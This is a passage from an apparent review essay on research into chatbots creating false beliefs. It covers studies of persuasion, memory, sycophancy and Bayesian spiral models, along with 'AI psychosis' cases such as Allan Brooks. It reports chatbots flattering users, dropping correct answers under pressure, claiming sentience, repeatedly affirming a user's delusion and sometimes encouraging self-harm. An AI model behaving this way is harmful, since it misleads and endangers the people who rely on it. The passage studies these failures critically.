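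Jones and colleagues also looked for a truth advantage, meaning that the AI adviser persuades people more often when it is right. Across the four experiments, counting only conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't have distorted the comparison, it persuaded people 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. Almost all of the advantage came from people who were confident in their original answer. The estimated difference was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% sure and about 17 points for those who were 90% sure.

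The vigilance account predicts this result, but it isn't very reassuring. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People also tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know, where a truth advantage would be smallest.

The advantage also seems to depend on hearing an argument. Some participants in the third experiment got only a one-line hint that named the "correct" answer. In the early questions without feedback, they switched 25% of the time when the hint was true and 32% of the time when it was false. A hint is much less persuasive than a conversation, but it also gives people no argument to check.

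People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it, but those who enjoy thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade. Of the tactics the researchers looked at, only flattery in the adviser's first message was associated with successful persuasion. The researchers didn't vary flattery at random, so this doesn't show that it caused the success.

An ordinary assistant is in some ways less dangerous than these advisers, because it doesn't usually try to win and may back down when the user objects. The first three experiments also relied on students at one US university, and nobody measured whether people still believed the wrong answers the next day. But most people who ask an assistant a question never get a message afterwards with the correct answer.

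### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't know an answer can avoid a false belief by admitting it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether AI advice affects whether people do this. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer, and some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, an AI the researchers chose knowing that it almost always got these questions wrong.

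When no money was at stake, people without the AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people who could consult it declined 1% to 6%. The effect was just as large in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a summary above search results.

In the three experiments that scored the answers, people got 27.5% right without the AI and 9.2% right with it. The AI must therefore have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. If we count declined questions separately, the share of wrong answers roughly doubled, from about 45% to about 89%.

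Only the third of the five experiments measured confidence. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for those with it. Little of this gap can come from people reporting low confidence when they answer "I don't know", because people without AI gave that answer to only 17% of the questions in that experiment. Even if they reported zero confidence each time, their average confidence in their other answers would have been about 36.

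Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little. People with access to the AI asked it for advice somewhat less often and got about 16% right instead of 9%. But they still declined far fewer questions and got fewer right than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. They are right about the result, but the argument seems unfair to the participants, who had no way of knowing that the AI was so bad at these questions. An AI assistant would normally be a good source on films, and newer models got most of the six questions right. The experiments show that people couldn't tell this was an exception and became confident anyway. The researchers also chose questions that people can't easily reason about, so this is close to a worst case.

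### False health advice in a friendly tone

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either very conversational or less so, and people rated the very conversational version as more credible.

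This is compatible with the evidence that warmth isn't the main reason AI arguments work. In *Just the Facts*, people could judge the AI by the many pieces of evidence it presented. Someone who reads a single answer about ginger has much less to judge by, so the assistant's manner may matter more. Liao and Sundar also measured credibility, which tends to respond more strongly than belief does. McVerry doesn't give the size of the effect, so it might be small.

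One group of participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer, and a third had to click this button before continuing. The icon alone didn't make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claim.

The icon result fits the earlier finding that general warnings about AI do little to reduce the influence of a misleading article. The optional button result is harder to interpret, because the people who clicked it, nearly half of those given the choice, may have been suspicious already. Outside an experiment, checking usually takes more effort than pressing a button. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they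 click through to links.

### False details in people's memories

An assistant can also give people false beliefs about things they have seen. Psychologists have known for decades that a misleading question can change what a witness remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot makes this worse. They showed 200 people a video of a robbery and had most of them answer questions about it, five of which were misleading. One question mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

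Some people answered the questions in a survey, some answered a scripted chatbot, and some answered an LLM that responded to what they said. The LLM misled people in 36.4% of their answers to the misleading questions. People who talked to the LLM formed 1.7 times as many false memories as those who took the survey, and more than three times as many as a control group. A week later, they had just as many and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

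This is some of the only evidence that false beliefs from an AI last longer than a few minutes. The survey also created false memories, so the questions caused part of the effect. The LLM may have added to it by confirming and elaborating on people's mistaken answers.

*Slip Through the Chat* (2025), by several of the same researchers, studied reading instead of interviews. After reading an article, some of the 180 participants read a summary of it and others discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots were accurate, while others included false details. People who talked with the misleading chatbot were more likely to remember details that weren't in the article. The researchers planted the errors in both studies, so the results show what can happen when an assistant gets details wrong, but not how often assistants make such errors.

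### Why people can still learn from chatbots

Although people miss many errors, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found in trials with 2,858 people in the UK that using a chatbot increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). In a separate survey after the 2024 general election, they estimated that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote.

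In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, then spent about 18 to 20 minutes researching two of these topics. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and others used a search engine. Afterwards, both groups believed the true statements about their topics more and the false ones less.

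The improvement was nearly the same in both groups. Research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Luettgau and colleagues call this practically equivalent because their interval contains the whole range of differences they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Researchers usually claim equivalence only when the interval falls inside that range, so chatbots may have been somewhat better or worse than search. If the true difference was −0.09, people learned about a third less from chatbots than from search, but they still learned.

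The other 1,711 people used GPT-4o, which was given normal instructions, instructions to support the user's existing views, or instructions to argue for a randomly chosen side. These instructions made no clear difference to how well people told true statements from false ones. This is surprising, given how persuasive GPT-4o was in other experiments, but the trial may not have been able to detect persuasion. If the AI made people believe both true and false statements that favoured its side, the gap between their belief in true statements and their belief in false ones could have stayed the same.

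The trials and the error experiments are compatible because they measure different things. The trials measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate on average, which can happen even if people never notice a mistake. At the time of the trials, GPT-4o answered only 78% of questions about the UK election correctly, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*.

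Suppose someone who would get 60 out of 100 questions right alone accepts every answer from an assistant that gets 78 right. If the assistant's mistakes are spread evenly, it corrects about 31 of the person's 40 errors (0.78 × 40) and replaces about 13 of their 60 right answers with wrong ones (0.22 × 60). The person's score rises from 60 to 78, but they also acquire about 13 new false beliefs without noticing.

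The same habit of accepting answers did a lot of harm in the film experiments because the AI was nearly always wrong. As a rough rule, trusting an assistant improves people's beliefs when the assistant is more accurate than they would be on their own. This fits Levine's account of why trusting others usually works.

An assistant's mistakes won't be spread evenly. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answered about 79% of news questions correctly in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) explains that the chatbots read Hindi well but often failed to find the right Hindi article and answered from an English source with different facts. In one case, a chatbot gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 10%, while the figure in the BBC's Hindi article was 7%. A reader would see a plausible number in a fluent Hindi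 sentence, with little or no sign that the chatbot had used a different source.

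## Can a chatbot that agrees with its user strengthen false beliefs?

In most experiments so far, the false claim came from the chatbot, but it can also come from the user. For example, someone who suspects that a food additive is giving them headaches may ask a chatbot about it. If the chatbot tends to agree with its users, that person may become more convinced, whether or not the additive is to blame. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy.

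Researchers have measured sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with incorrect claims, endorsement of what users did in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question how they framed a request for advice. Only the first necessarily involves a false belief. A chatbot that tells a man he was right to skip his brother's wedding may be flattering him, but no fact can show that he is mistaken.

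### Why chatbots learn to agree

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. If raters even slightly favour answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

People seem to prefer sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants rated sycophantic replies as better than non-sycophantic ones, trusted the AI that gave them more and were more willing to use it again. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covered two of the three experiments, quality ratings were about 9% higher for the sycophantic replies. Training can pick up even a difference this small, and companies have little commercial reason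 to remove a trait that brings users back.

Sycophancy can also be a side effect of training a chatbot to sound warmer. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models this way and compared each with its original version. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

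Approval may not fully explain why chatbots agree with users. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggest that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it, or may continue the conversation in whatever way best fits what the user has said. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that a user's stated opinion can override learned facts late in a model's internal processing.

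### How easily models give up a correct answer

The most recent large test is *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report by UNESCO and University College London. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and fabricating evidence. Every model backed down on some answers, and a few agreed with false claims, such as that something other than carbon dioxide is the main cause of global warming.

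About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. The models still seem to have kept most of their correct answers, since repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026). Together, the two figures suggest that bare disagreement was enough to overturn roughly a quarter of the answers. A user who says only "I don't think that's right" gives the model no reason to change its answer, whereas fabricated evidence at least gives it one.

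The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes a test of seven models in longer conversations that contained repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed the misinformation most readily and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, where users are least able to notice a false statement. Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again. The newest model tested was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, so the climate study is a better guide to current systems.

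A chatbot that never changed its answer when a user objected would be no better, because users sometimes have to point out its errors. Four of the Arizona models corrected all of their own errors when given a second chance. Batista and Griffiths cite a study by Fanous and colleagues that reported sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but the models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. In the rest of the sycophantic cases, they changed a wrong answer to a right one. Some of those changes were presumably models accepting a good correction.

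### A model of how a spiral could develop

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user, the user becomes a little more confident and says so, and the chatbot agrees again. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. If she still becomes confident in a false belief, careless thinking can't be the only cause.

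The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts at 50% and the chatbot doesn't know the answer either. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. She picks it in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately collects two relevant facts, such as a study's result and a news story about a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
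3. The chatbot tells her about one of the facts. An impartial reply reports one at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whichever one most increases her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Sycophancy in this model is a single number, the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. The chatbot is not set up to persuade the user for or against vaccines, and it supports her equally whether she says they are safe or dangerous.

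A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how much the fourth step matters. Suppose a man wonders whether a supplement has improved his memory. Half the evidence supports the idea and half counts against it, and each item favours its side by 1.5 to 1, so the evidence as a whole favours neither side. An impartial chatbot that reported five items of each kind would leave his belief unchanged. A sycophantic chatbot would report only the items that support the idea.

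He begins at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. Each report multiplies his odds by 1.5.

| Favourable reports | Odds that the supplement works | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

Every report may be true, and the user's arithmetic is right. His only mistake is to treat the reports as a fair sample. If he knew that the chatbot would pass on only favourable items, he would learn nothing new from them and stay at 50%.

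Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds. The term overstates what they simulated, because this user would change her mind if the evidence changed. With their numbers, each report again favours one side by 1.5 to 1. 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1, so she must hear at least 12 more reports for the false claim than for the true one.

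### What the simulations found

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and the rate of spirals rose to 50% when every reply was. A chatbot that is always sycophantic gives replies that don't depend on the facts, so the user's final belief depends on which opinion she happened to voice early on.

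To check that sycophancy was responsible, and not just false information, they also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer, because each new falsehood was as likely to undo the effect of the last one as to add to it.

One obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from saying anything false. Chandra and colleagues tested this by making it choose only between the two true facts it had collected. Working through the rules of their model gives roughly these rates of spiralling, for a user who believes that the chatbot is impartial:

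| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot must report true facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Half | About 30% | About 5% |
| All | 50% | About 15% |

Barring the chatbot from making false claims helps a lot, but spirals still happen because it can choose which truths to mention, much as in paltering. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot would give her a misleading fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two facts it can choose from is misleading, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

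The model probably overstates how well this remedy would work in practice, because a real chatbot has far more than two facts to choose from. With ten, it could find a true but misleading one more than 99% of the time, so truthfulness would barely protect the user.

### Why a warning doesn't fully work

The other remedy is to tell the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. In this version, she knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it does so. She starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely. After each reply, she updates both her belief about vaccines and her estimate of how sycophantic the chatbot is.

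A user who suspects the chatbot of sycophancy spirals much less often than an unsuspecting one. When the chatbot is very sycophantic, she notices that it always agrees with her and stops giving its replies much weight. She is easier to mislead when the chatbot is moderately sycophantic. If half of the replies are honest, she can't tell which half, and ignoring them all would mean throwing away real evidence. So she gives every reply some weight, and now and then a run of flattering replies looks enough like honest evidence to mislead her. The rate of spirals was significantly above the baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic.

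Even when the chatbot was truthful and the user had been warned about sycophancy, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot once 20% of replies were sycophantic. Among warned users, the truthful chatbot caused spirals more often than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think its bias is harder to detect because it sometimes has to report facts the user won't like.

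However, the effect that remains after a warning is small. If a rational user has a correct picture of how the chatbot works, the rules of probability limit her to reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood in no more than about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter with so many users, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

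Real warnings will work less well than this, because labels don't explain a chatbot's exact strategy and readers aren't perfect statisticians. People may also notice sycophancy and not mind it. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some users became more sceptical of a chatbot that always agreed, while others accepted its behaviour or even liked it. One user described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

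### The experiment with a right answer

Batista and Griffiths reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Suppose 30 out of 100 rational people favour the correct explanation and 70 favour a wrong one. Each of them then talks to a chatbot that offers only examples that fit that person's own explanation. On average, about 30 people will still favour the correct explanation and 70 the wrong one, but they will all be more confident.

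Researchers tested this on 557 people recruited online, using a classic psychology puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Most people guess something like "numbers that go up by two", but here the rule was only that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and got a new example from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the AI chose its examples. When they gave it instructions for choosing, the examples always fitted the true rule.

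| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, so they couldn't use it to learn which was right. People shown random even numbers could quickly rule the guess out.

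This is the only main experiment on sycophancy that clearly measured false belief, because its puzzle has a right answer. But participants came up with the wrong rule themselves, and the ordinary chatbot raised their confidence by only about 5 points. Most of the 62-point gap between the first and last rows comes from people who lost confidence when they saw random examples. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an AI can fail to correct a false belief than that it can strengthen one.

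The planned comparison between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. More people also dropped out when the examples were random. In that group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guess. Even if everyone who dropped out of the random-examples group had failed to find the rule, about 25% of the group would still have found it, four times the rate for ordinary GPT-5.1.

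It is also debatable whether the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. A sequence like 8-10-12 is an obvious one to offer someone who has just seen 2-4-6, whatever they have guessed. A fifth group talked with an AI told to validate them enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Praise alone clearly didn't keep people from the answer, and whether they found it depended on which examples they saw.

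### Experiments on certainty and on being in the right

The other two main studies are larger, but neither measured belief in a false factual claim. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. After brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme political attitudes and were more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

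A more extreme attitude to gun control isn't a false belief, and someone can become more certain of a reasonable view. The self-ratings are closer to evidence of false beliefs, since most people can't be much more intelligent than average, but we can't tell which participants were wrong about themselves.

Rathje and colleagues also found that one-sided facts explained the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations. This agrees with the number puzzle and with *Just the Facts*, where evidence mattered far more than friendliness. Flattery had a much better chance to work here than in those conspiracy experiments, but the selection of facts still seems to be what changed people's attitudes. Flattery may matter indirectly, by bringing people back for more one-sided facts.

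Cheng and colleagues studied how people judge their own conduct. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had ruled against the poster, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the other version. They were also about half a point less willing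 to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, where ratings of being in the right differed by about 2.1 and 1.6 points.

These differences don't show how far the sycophantic AI moved anyone from where they began. In the imagined conflicts, the other reply told people they were in the wrong, so some of the difference is probably due to that reply making people more self-critical. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* better separates the effects of agreement and criticism by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges the user.

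"I was in the right" is usually a moral judgement, and a Reddit vote can't establish it as fact. But such judgements often rest on factual beliefs, such as what the other person knew or intended. In the preprint, the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. After such a conversation, a user might well form a false belief about why the other person is angry, but nobody measured this.

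The effects hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. They conclude in the preprint that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable people. The size and breadth of the effects make that plausible for mentally healthy adults, although mental illness is not among the traits they list. A friendly, human-like style made no clear difference to people's judgements, nor did telling them that the reply came from a person. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected, and Rathje and colleagues found that people see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

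### How far does the model fit real users?

The result depends heavily on the simulated user starting out undecided. If she begins only 5% convinced that vaccines are dangerous, she will nearly always say that they are safe, and the chatbot will support that view. Even if half of the replies are sycophantic and the chatbot can invent facts, she spirals in less than 0.1% of conversations, compared with about 30% for a user who starts at 50%. In this model, sycophancy amplifies whatever someone already leans towards, so it also makes people who are right more confident.

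Real people may not get the full benefit of this, because what they type isn't a fair sample of what they believe. A parent who is 95% sure that a vaccine is safe may open a chatbot only to ask about their remaining doubt. A chatbot that takes the question as a statement of opinion would validate a worry that the parent barely holds. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searching for information often typed terms that reflected their hypothesis, such as "caffeine health risks", and didn't recognise that these were biased.

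The model also assumes that every reply counts as fresh evidence. In a real conversation, a reply may only reword an earlier one. A careful person would give the repeated claim no extra weight, but repetition makes claims feel truer, so others might give it some. No experiment has gone on long enough to test this. A spiral in the model takes at least 12 rounds, while the number puzzle lasted three rounds and the conversations about real conflicts lasted eight turns. The recorded cases of users who spiralled involve much longer exchanges.

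Some evidence suggests that sycophancy does less damage when people are looking up facts. In the UK trials by Luettgau and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to support people's existing views did not clearly make their beliefs less accurate. But the participants were answering questions about several political topics, and probably few of them were defending a theory they were attached to.

The least realistic assumption is that the user hears from nobody else. Chandra and colleagues' numbers allow a rough estimate of how much other sources could help. An impartial fact points towards the truth 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time, so on average it undoes only a fifth of one misleading report. If a user has settled on the false claim, and the chatbot always agrees and can make things up, the user would need about five impartial facts from elsewhere to offset each reply. If the chatbot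 can only choose between two true facts, one or two would be enough.

Some sources count for much more than that. If she trusts her doctor enough to treat the doctor's opinion as 20 to 1 evidence, one appointment would cancel about seven of the chatbot's reports. Friends who don't share her suspicion could help in the same way.

People may not consult these other sources, however. Someone who thinks their chatbot is unbiased has little reason to check what it tells them, and few ChatGPT users say they click on its links. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that talking to people came to seem like harder work. If that also makes users less likely to ask a friend or a doctor, sycophancy would reduce their reliance on other sources, which is the main thing that keeps real users from behaving like the simulated one.

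## Have people with no history of mental illness developed delusions through chatbots?

Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described people who developed strange and damaging beliefs over days or weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Some thought they had made a great scientific discovery, and others thought the chatbot was conscious. The popular name for this is "AI psychosis".

Several people who developed delusions while using chatbots reportedly had no history of mental illness, and some of these reports are credible. It is much harder to show that a particular person was healthy beforehand, or would have stayed well without the chatbot.

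### Why clinicians dispute the name

Psychosis can include delusions, hallucinations such as hearing voices, and disordered thinking. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the reported cases mostly involve delusions without the other symptoms, which is why some people prefer the term "AI-associated delusions". The psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon (2026) points out in *Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ in patients are emerging* that "AI psychosis" isn't a formal diagnosis.

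The name also covers several different situations. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous complains that people use it whenever AI is involved at all. He and his co-authors distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play:

- A catalyst triggers psychotic symptoms in someone who has never had a psychotic illness.
- An amplifier worsens symptoms that someone already has.
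- A co-author helps to develop a story that encourages someone to do something risky.
- An object is what the delusion is about, as when someone believes that a chatbot has supernatural powers.

A chatbot could make a healthy person ill only by acting as a catalyst. When Torous first read about AI psychosis, he expected many patients to come to his clinic with it, but they never did. He thinks catalyst cases are possible but very rare.

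### The case of Allan Brooks

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his young son showed him a video about it. He had used the chatbot before for recipes and financial advice, according to Futurism. Within three weeks, he believed he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam, according to a New York Times article republished by DT Next.

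Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT was more than a million words long. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT encouraged his grandiose ideas and led him to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. KION reports that he tried desperately to alert government officials and academics. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and it reassured him every time. Like the simulated user in the Bayesian model of spiralling, he seems to have got most of his evidence from the chatbot.

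Brooks got out of the delusion with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then confronted ChatGPT, which finally replied that none of it was real. He told Michigan Public (2026) that this was the most traumatic experience of his life and that he had no previous mental health problems. He is now in therapy and helps lead the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots.

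This case is among the best documented of its kind, because reporters had a transcript of some 3,000 pages. But the transcript can't show that he was well beforehand. Many outlets say he had no history of mental illness, but they may all be relying on his own account and the original Times report. He had also been through a divorce and closed his business. And he spent 300 hours talking to the chatbot in 21 days, more than 14 hours a day, which can't have left much time for sleep or other people.

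It is also debatable whether Brooks had a delusion in the clinical sense. A delusion should resist contrary evidence, but he kept asking whether the discovery was real and gave it up after getting a different answer elsewhere. On the other hand, he held the belief for weeks and acted on it. Another man, identified in reports as James, thought he had to rescue his chatbot and began to doubt this while reading about Brooks in the newspaper. Both men may have had something between an ordinary false belief and a delusion, which would make their cases more relevant to healthy people.

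### What "no history" leaves out

Doctors have described at least one person with no previous psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case, a 26-year-old woman. However, people with no history of psychosis may still have a history of other mental illness. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which lists reported cases, includes a person with no earlier psychosis or mania who had depression, anxiety and ADHD.

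Another person on that list was a 30-year-old autistic man with no previous psychiatric incidents, who developed grandiose delusions and went to hospital repeatedly. He had slept very little and sent over 1,400 messages in 48 hours, an average of about one every two minutes. Severe sleep loss can contribute to psychosis, and mania can make people sleep less and write more, so we can't tell from the messages alone whether the chatbot use came before his illness.

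A lack of recorded mental illness is weak evidence of health for other reasons too. Earlier symptoms may have gone undiagnosed, and Torous warns that media reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia. Drugs can also cause delusions. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose case might have looked like AI psychosis if doctors had seen only his chat history.

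No one has a history of schizophrenia before they first become ill with it. Some people will be using chatbots when that happens, so we would expect some cases with "no history" even if chatbots had no effect. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that some researchers concede nobody can currently tell which of the reported patients already had risk factors for psychosis.

### What 185 people reported

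*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed accounts sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. The project's website invited people to report harm to their own mental health or that of someone they knew. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, the researchers had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 second-hand ones, mostly from relatives and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account.

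| | First-hand | Second-hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| Previous mental illness | 54.7% | 8.9% (form didn't ask) | 32.4% |
| Previous psychotic disorder | 8.4% | 3.3% (form didn't ask) | 5.9% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | 44.9% |

The second-hand form had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 32.4% counts only people whose diagnosis the writer happened to mention. The other two-thirds were not necessarily previously healthy. Among people who reported their own experience, more than half had a previous diagnosis.

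The 44.9% figure is also unreliable because the raters agreed only weakly on whether a report described a first mental illness (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). And a first mental illness doesn't necessarily involve delusions. Among the first-hand accounts, 46 described delusions and 43 mentioned no earlier diagnosis, but these totals alone don't show how many did both.

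Delusions were most often grandiose (56.9% of the 102 reports with delusions), and nearly half involved a belief that the AI was conscious. The chatbot reportedly validated the person's beliefs in 49% of these cases. Of all 185 reports, 39 mentioned a hospital admission, 31 a lost job and four a death by suicide.

None of these percentages is a rate among chatbot users, because the form reached only people who found the project and wanted to report harm, not heavy users who came to no harm. The project could have received about the same number of reports whether a thousand people had been affected or a million. People who were still deluded probably wouldn't have reported themselves, since they would have thought nothing was wrong. Morrin and colleagues describe their results as an early signal of possible harm, not as evidence of how common it is or what causes it.

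### Inside the conversations

Chat logs are better evidence of what happened because they don't depend on memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers defined 28 things a message might do, such as express a delusional belief or claim that the chatbot is sentient, and used a Gemini model to label the messages. They checked its labels against human raters on 560 messages, and it was right about 78% of the time.

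About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their own. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance. One chatbot called a user's thought "the kind of thing that becomes multi-billion-dollar IP".

Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely to prompt them.

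The chatbots handled talk of self-harm inconsistently. Users expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses for the users, so we can't tell from these logs whether any of them were mentally healthy beforehand. They also left out logs with no sign of delusions. Many of the 19 users came from the Human Line Project, as did the 185 accounts, so the two studies may partly describe the same people.

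### Did the chatbot influence the user?

A chatbot that endorses a delusion may only be following a user who would have kept believing it anyway. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logs from apparently the same 19 people. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, nearly twice the users' rate of 15.3%.

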